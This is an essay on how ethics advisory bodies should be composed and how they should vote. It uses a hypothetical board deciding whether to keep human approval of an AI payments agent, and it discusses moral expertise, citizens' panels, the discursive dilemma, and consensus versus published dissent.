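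The grid also shows when a debate about values is worth having. If everyone accepts the 20% forecast, members can stop arguing about whether to count the small businesses, because the advice is the same either way. The advice does depend on that choice if everyone accepts 2%, and more engineering work will not help them make it.

The grid also helps members tell whether a call for more evidence is a way to delay. A member with a 1% threshold who wants to wait for a better forecast should be able to say what result would change her mind. She has a good reason to ask for a study if she thinks the chance could turn out to be below 1%, but if she is sure it lies between 2% and 20%, waiting would only postpone a decision her own values already support.

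Finally, the board can change the restriction. Under the threshold formula, a restriction that costs a tenth as much and prevents the same losses has a threshold a tenth as high. Suppose the company could get most of its savings by requiring approval only for large payments and unusual batches, and still catch the fault just as well. The two thresholds would fall from 1% and 10% to 0.1% and 1%. The advice in all four cells would then be to restrict, so the board could advise without settling the forecast or the value of a small business. The engineers would still have to plant a few errors to test whether the cheaper check catches the fault.

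## Who should judge which question, and how should a divided body vote?

A cheaper safeguard sometimes makes a board's disagreement irrelevant. When it doesn't, the board has to decide whose judgment counts on each premise and how to combine the members' answers. The engineers who tested the payments agent know more than the other members about how many payments will go wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is similarly better at judging how many wrong payments the company may impose on its customers.

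### Is anyone an expert on values?

Mary Warnock denied that ethical experts exist, but the philosopher Peter Singer had defended the opposite view in a short 1972 article, "Moral Experts". He argued that someone who understands moral concepts and arguments, and has time to gather the facts and think about them, should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone without these advantages. Several philosophers have since agreed with him. A 2016 report from ARENA, a research centre at the University of Oslo, assumed that moral expertise exists and judged the European Union's ethics group by how well its members performed as moral experts.

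Singer's claim requires only that some moral conclusions rest on better reasons than others, which most people assume whenever they argue about right and wrong. However, it is hard to check who has moral expertise. A board can compare an engineer's forecast with the number of payments that later went wrong, but no later event will show that a philosopher was right to call 10 wrong payments acceptable. The board therefore can't use track records to choose between two philosophers who disagree.

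Experiments also give some reason for doubt. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that changing the order of a set of moral dilemmas affected philosophers' verdicts roughly as much as other people's. In *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority*, Dowding (2023) cites this and similar studies as evidence that moral philosophers are just as subject to bias as other people. But quick verdicts on brief hypothetical cases may be a poor guide to how someone reasons over several months on a committee, with colleagues who object.

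David Archard, a philosopher who later chaired the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, raised a deeper objection in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*. He argued that philosophers have no separate source of moral knowledge, because even a highly developed moral theory rests on common-sense morality, the basic precepts that ordinary people already know and live by. If a theory implied that cruelty for fun was fine, people would reject the theory. Archard allowed that philosophers may have limited expertise in developing a full set of moral judgments, but he thought respect for autonomy and democracy should stop them from wanting other people to defer to them.

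In *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts! A Reply to David Archard*, Gordon (2014) rejects the argument from common-sense morality. Archard's premise seems right, but it doesn't rule out every kind of expertise. Theories of English grammar are anchored in what ordinary speakers say, yet a linguist can explain the rules better than most speakers can. The linguist can't, however, declare that all ordinary speakers are speaking English wrongly. By analogy, a philosopher could help a board see what its members' convictions imply without having the authority to replace those convictions.

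The political scientist Maria Hedlund draws roughly the same line in *Ethicisation and Reliance on Ethics Expertise* (2023). She distinguishes ethics expertise, which is skill in clarifying moral concepts, positions and arguments, from moral expertise, which would be skill in judging what is right. On the payments board, an ethics expert might point out that a member who treats a refund as full compensation is assuming that a late payroll does no lasting harm. That would help the member think while leaving the choice of *t*, the acceptable number of extra errors, to the whole board.

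Conditional advice of the form "if you hold these values, do this" removes less of the adviser's influence than it seems to, unless the values are precise enough to have only one plausible implication. Suppose the company's only stated principle is to "treat customers fairly", and the board asks its philosopher what this implies for *t*. The principle is too vague to settle whether *t* should be 10 or 40, so any definite answer will include the philosopher's own judgment.

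Dowding thinks ethics commissions have a different kind of authority from engineers. People may reasonably accept an engineer's claim just because an engineer made it. A government gives weight to a commission's advice because it appointed the commission and needs some body to work through the question. But the government still has to assess the commission's reasons, and voters will hold it responsible for the resulting law. This seems right for most of the bodies in the record. It also means a commission should write arguments a minister can follow. Otherwise the minister must either ignore an unelected adviser who may well be right or give that adviser more influence than other citizens have.

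### Four models of an ethics commission

People who disagree about moral expertise will want different people on a commission. In *Why Ethics Commissions?* (2023), the political theorist Eilev Hegstad distinguishes four models, which differ in the expertise members should have and in the commission's relationship to the public and to politics. The models have roughly the following aims, each of which calls for a different membership.

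| Model | What the commission should produce | Members it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Commission consensus | Advice that all its members can accept after discussion | People from varied fields who are willing to give ground |
| Society-proxy | Advice that the wider society could be expected to reach | People who resemble the public or know its views well |
| Correctness | The best-supported moral answer | People who reason best about ethics |
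| Deep pluralism | A fair account of a disagreement that may never end | Able defenders of rival moral outlooks |

The President's Commission, which wrote the 1981 report on death, worked mostly in the first way, and its members tried hard to agree. Leon Kass wanted the President's Council to set out competing moral positions in depth, which is closer to deep pluralism. The lack of a track record is most damaging to the correctness model, because somebody has to pick the best moral reasoners before the commission can start. A society-proxy of fifteen people can't resemble a whole country, and it will resemble the country even less after a year of reading and expert hearings.

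OsloMet's *The role of ethics commissions and moral experts in democracies* describes another article by Hegstad, who asks whether commissions should consist of moral experts within different "comprehensive doctrines", John Rawls's term for general outlooks on what matters in life, such as Catholicism or utilitarianism. Hegstad explores this as a way to make experts easier to find. A government might be able to tell who reasons well as a Catholic or as a utilitarian without first deciding which outlook is true. But many people don't hold any tidy doctrine, and a commission of doctrinal experts could easily overlook them.

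In *Taking the Political Context Seriously* (2026), Hegstad argues that critics have judged commissions by the wrong standards. The academic standard is whether the reasoning is good enough for a scholarly audience, and the pragmatic standard is practical success, such as whether the government took the advice. Hegstad instead proposes a political standard based on what a commission contributes to public debate. By this standard, a commission should help people to be well informed (the epistemic side), to take part as equals (the democratic side) and to treat one another with respect (the ethical side).

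On this view, a commission's most important job is "moral cartography", which means seriously considering a range of views, including those that depend on a religion or another comprehensive doctrine. An earlier conference version, Hegstad's *Taking the political context seriously*, says that recommendations and their justifications should meet the requirements of public reason, but the cartography need not. Public reason is the idea that the state should justify its laws with reasons that citizens of different faiths and outlooks can recognise as reasons. A commission on embryo research could therefore explain in full the belief that an embryo has a soul, but it couldn't base its recommendation on that belief.

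Some religious citizens will object that the recommendation then leaves out the reason they care about most. Hegstad's division at least ensures that the commission examines that reason in print, which a plain recommendation would not do. The political standard is also demanding for companies, because a board whose advice stays inside the company contributes nothing to public debate, however good its reasoning. OpenAI's well-being council would do poorly by this standard, because its advice on erotic conversations reached the public through a newspaper.

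### Lay members and citizens' panels

If nobody has special authority over values, there is a strong case for including people who are neither ethicists nor scientists. In *Public Moral Discourse*, a philosopher's account of how ethics commissions reason, Brock (1995) noted that professional ethicists are typically a small minority on American commissions. He thought this appropriate because everyone does moral reasoning, unlike cell biology. Ethicists contribute their training in criticising arguments, but they do the same kind of reasoning as the other members.

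Lay members may also know about harms the experts have missed, as a shop owner would know what a late payroll does to a small firm. But one or two lay people on a board of specialists can find it hard to challenge them, and whoever appoints the lay members can choose people who are unlikely to try. A citizens' panel reduces both problems because a larger group, often chosen partly by lot, studies one question and writes its own conclusions. The Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees' *Methods for ethical assessment* describes consensus conferences, a Danish format in which lay people question experts, and reports that Norwegian bodies used them for genetically modified food in 1996 and 2001. Bioethics Today's *Resurrecting the Presidential Commission For The Study of Bioethical Issues* argues for adding such panels to a new American bioethics commission.

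A British experiment shows how a panel can concentrate on the value question. In 2019 researchers gathered two 18-member citizens' juries for five days. For each of four tasks, the jurors had to choose between AI systems that differed in accuracy and in how well they could explain their decisions. The tasks were diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to patients, screening job applicants and deciding which offenders should enter a rehabilitation scheme. The juries favoured accuracy over explanations in the two medical cases, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy in the other two.

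The researchers had fixed the accuracy of each system in advance, so the jurors only had to decide how much accuracy to give up for an explanation. If a board of AI specialists had assumed that patients always want explanations, the jurors' choices would have given it reason to reconsider. But 36 volunteers can't establish what the British public wants, and real decisions rarely come with agreed accuracy figures. Whoever supplies the figures and picks the expert witnesses can influence the result.

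### When the premises and the conclusion get different majorities

A board has to combine its members' judgments, and an ordinary vote can produce a strange result. Suppose three members of the payments board agree that the company should keep human approval if dropping it would cause more than 10 extra wrong payments a month and if more than 10 would be unacceptable. A expects 30 and would accept up to 10. B also expects 30 but would accept up to 40. C expects 5 and would accept up to 10.

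| Member | More than 10 extra errors? | More than 10 unacceptable? | Keep approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

Although every member is consistent, the board accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in courts with several judges, and philosophers now call the general version the discursive dilemma. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting rule can always give the group a complete and consistent set of judgments while meeting three conditions. The rule must accept any consistent set of views from the members, give every member equal weight, and decide every proposition in the same way from the members' views on that proposition alone.

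Under conclusion-based voting, the board votes only on whether to keep approval, and most members vote no. This respects what the majority wants, but the board can't explain its advice. It can't tell the company that errors will be rare, because most members think they won't be, and it can't say the errors are acceptable either.

Under premise-based voting, the board votes on each premise and lets the conclusion follow, so the advice is to keep approval. The board's argument is coherent, but two of its three members disagree with the conclusion. Judges have occasionally accepted this kind of result. In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether police had coerced a murder suspect's confession and, if so, whether using it at trial had been harmless. Justice Anthony Kennedy thought the confession was not coerced, so in his view the conviction should have stood.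 But five other justices thought it was coerced. Kennedy accepted their finding for the purposes of the case, agreed that the error was not harmless and cast the fifth vote for a new trial.

The choice of procedure also affects which mistakes a board is likely to make. Suppose each premise has a correct answer, and each of three members is right about each premise 80% of the time, independently of the others. If both premises are true, the board should keep approval. Premise-based voting gives that advice about 80% of the time and conclusion-based voting only about 70%, because a member has to get both premises right to vote for it. If only one premise is true, the board should drop approval, and conclusion-based voting is right slightly more often, 93% of the time against 91%. A board that thinks a missed danger is worse than a needless precaution therefore has some reason to vote on the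 premises.

Premise-based voting is easier to manipulate, though. If B mainly wants to remove the approval step, she can pretend to doubt the engineers' forecast. The technical premise then fails 2 to 1, and she gets her way. Franz Dietrich and List showed in 2007 that this is a general weakness of premise-based voting when members care about the outcome and not the reasons for it. Asking members to explain their votes in writing would help, since B would have to say what is wrong with the forecast.

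Voting on the premises can also go badly wrong. Suppose any one of three dangers would be enough to justify keeping approval: large-scale fraud, bankruptcies among customers, or a leak of their bank details. Each of the three members believes in a different danger and dismisses the other two. Every danger then loses by 2 to 1, so under premise-based voting the body would advise the company to drop a safeguard that all three members want to keep. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked for the National Commission in the 1970s, recalled that its members often agreed on what to recommend but gave different reasons. A strict vote on the reasons might have destroyed that agreement.

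The wording of the premises can also distort the result. A member who expects only 5 extra errors but can't accept even one would have to reject the first premise in the table, although she wants to keep approval. The board can avoid this by asking each member how many errors they expect and how many they would accept, then taking the middle answer to each question. For A, B and C the middle answers are 30 and 10, so the advice is again to keep approval. This works well for quantities but doesn't help much with questions such as whether customers have really consented.

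Unlike a court, an advisory body doesn't have to produce a single binding verdict, so it can publish the votes on the premises along with the vote on the conclusion and point out where they conflict. The company would learn that two of the three members oppose keeping approval, but for incompatible reasons, which is more useful than either verdict alone. If the sponsor insists on one recommendation, the board should choose its procedure before anyone knows how the votes will fall, because otherwise each side will prefer whichever procedure favours it.

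### Letting specialists decide what they know best

List also discusses a distributed version of premise-based voting. The group divides into subgroups, each votes only on the premise it knows most about, and their combined results determine the conclusion. On a nine-member payments board, for example, three engineers might decide how many errors to expect while other members decide how many are acceptable.

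Letting only the three engineers vote on the forecast could make it much more accurate. If each engineer is right 80% of the time and they judge independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. This is the chance that all three are right (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384). If the other six members also vote but merely guess, the majority of nine is right only about 74% of the time, because the guessers often outvote the engineers.

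The result depends heavily on how much the other members know. If they are right 60% of the time instead of 50%, the nine-member majority is right about 86% of the time. At 65%, the full board does very slightly better than the engineers alone. Intelligent generalists who have read a clear briefing might well reach that level on some questions. The case for leaving a vote to specialists is strongest when the other members would be guessing, as they might be about how a new model behaves under attack.

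Independence is the weaker assumption. Three engineers who read the same test log will tend to make the same mistake, and if they always err together, their majority is right 80% of the time, no more often than one engineer alone. Their judgment may also be worse than chance on an unfamiliar question. If each is right only 40% of the time and they err independently, voting lowers that to about 35%. This can happen with AI. Most of the forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave low odds to results that AI systems reached within three years, and counting their votes would have made a shared error look like a firm finding.

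For the value premise, it isn't clear what "right 80% of the time" would mean. Someone who believes in moral truth can make sense of the phrase but can't measure the percentage, and someone who doesn't will think the calculation irrelevant. People are usually given a vote on what is acceptable for reasons of fairness, since the decision affects them and nobody's view should count for more than anyone else's. Adding six members who know nothing about software does no harm on that question and may make the vote more representative. Terms that mix technical and value judgments cause trouble for both subgroups, since engineers voting on whether the agent is "unsafe" must also settle part of the value question.

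Voting settles many political questions, but even a fair vote can't show that a policy is just, because that depends on the quality of the arguments. Brock observed that it would be odd for a commission to announce, by 6 votes to 5, that patients have a moral right to refuse life-sustaining treatment. A majority that narrow may also reflect who happened to be appointed, since one different member could reverse it. One British adviser told Pykett and colleagues that appointments to ethics bodies are "mostly about accidental networking".

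Brock gives another reason not to divide the work too neatly. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend, and then learn that keeping the promise will cost you a fortune. You can't answer the moral question of whether you should still go by considering only the promise and leaving the money to someone else. Similarly, a subgroup that judges acceptable risk needs to know what the approval step costs, how the errors affect customers and what the alternatives are. The engineers can have the only vote on the forecast, but the other members still need to question them about it before voting on anything else.

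### Agreement or published dissent

Many bodies prefer not to vote, and about half of the national committees in the 2018 survey decided by consensus alone. Unanimous advice is harder for a government to ignore, and trying to agree can give people good reasons to change their minds. Some members of the President's Commission began its work on dying patients convinced that doctors must never withdraw life-sustaining treatment. The members started from a point they all accepted, that patients may refuse treatment that offers them nothing they value, and reached much wider agreement from there.

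*The Value of Consensus* (Institute of Medicine, 1995) distinguishes types of consensus and relates them to compromise and majority rule. Members of an advisory body may share both a conclusion and the reasons for it, or reach the same conclusion for different reasons. They may also settle for a text that nobody thinks best, as the European Union's expert group did when it replaced "red lines" with "critical concerns". The difference matters when new evidence appears, because members who share their reasons will probably respond to it in the same way, while those who compromised may stop agreeing.

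There is also a democratic objection. *Ethics expertise in political regulation of biomedicine* argues that politicians who ask bioethics councils for a consensus on value questions turn ethics expertise into alleged moral expertise. The council then announces the right answer instead of clarifying the disagreement, which makes it harder for citizens to see that they could reasonably choose differently. This objection is strongest when a council is unanimous and says little about the alternatives. It would largely not apply to a unanimous report that describes the rejected views fairly.

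Politicians may not even need an ethics council to agree. *How Politics Deals with Expert Dissent* (2010), a study of ethics councils by the sociologists Alexander Bogner and Wolfgang Menz, argues that people expect experts to disagree about ethics, so dissent doesn't discredit a council in the way that dissent about a technical risk might. Dissent also gives politicians room to decide for themselves. In March 2011, for example, the German Ethics Council split over whether to allow genetic testing of IVF embryos before implantation, with 13 members favouring limited permission and 11 favouring a ban. Parliament voted for limited permission that July. Legislators on both sides could cite support from many council members, but none could claim that the experts had settled the matter.

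The drawback of that freedom is that a politician who has already decided can quote whichever half of the council agrees. Consensus doesn't fully prevent the selective use of advice. A British adviser described "ethics shopping" to Pykett and colleagues, in which officials take a question to the committees they already know. An Australian adviser had seen public bodies appoint advisers to "rubber-stamp" a project and earn it a "gold ethics star". Published dissent at least makes selective use easier to expose, since anyone can read the half that the politician left out.

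The interviews also suggest that national habits differ. The German council has 26 members, half nominated by the federal government and half by parliament, who serve four-year terms renewable once. It publishes minority opinions and explains the ethical principles behind them, although scholars often describe German politics as consensus-seeking. One German adviser recalled that it was clear from the start that the council would not reach consensus on its vaccination opinion, and the question was whether to bring out the dissent and explain the reasons for it. An Australian adviser described a committee that submitted several position statements after long discussion failed to produce agreement.

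In 2024, Pykett and colleagues conducted these interviews with 24 of the 74 people they had listed as possible interviewees in Britain, 20 of 85 in Germany and 16 of 23 in Australia. Most of those listed in Britain and Germany did not take part, and people with strong views about ethics advice may have been more willing to talk. The interviews are good evidence of how advisers understand their work, but they can't show whether published dissent leads to better policy.

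The council's December 2021 advice on compulsory Covid-19 vaccination shows how publishing a detailed split can inform legislators. Germany had just made vaccination compulsory for health and care staff. Of the council's 24 members, 20 supported extending the duty and four opposed it. Within the majority, 13 wanted to include all adults and seven wanted to include only people at particular risk from the disease, a difference that a count of 20 to 4 would have hidden. When parliament considered a duty for people aged 60 and over in April 2022, legislators could see that a narrower duty of this kind had probably had wider support on the council than a duty for everyone. They still rejected it, but by then the Omicron variant, which usually caused milder illness, had replaced the variant the council had mainly considered.

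A vote count is much more informative when the dissenters say which premise they reject. The fetal tissue panel's 18 to 3 vote and Axon's 8 to 4 vote show how divided those bodies were, but not whether the minority rejected a technical premise or a value premise. If readers mistake a dispute about a forecast for a difference of values, a company can pick the forecast it likes best.

On the payments board, A, B and C should each publish how many extra errors they expect and how many they would accept. If a trial then finds only 5 extra errors a month, the company can see from the published opinion that A's reason for keeping the approval step no longer holds, and that all three members should be willing to drop it.
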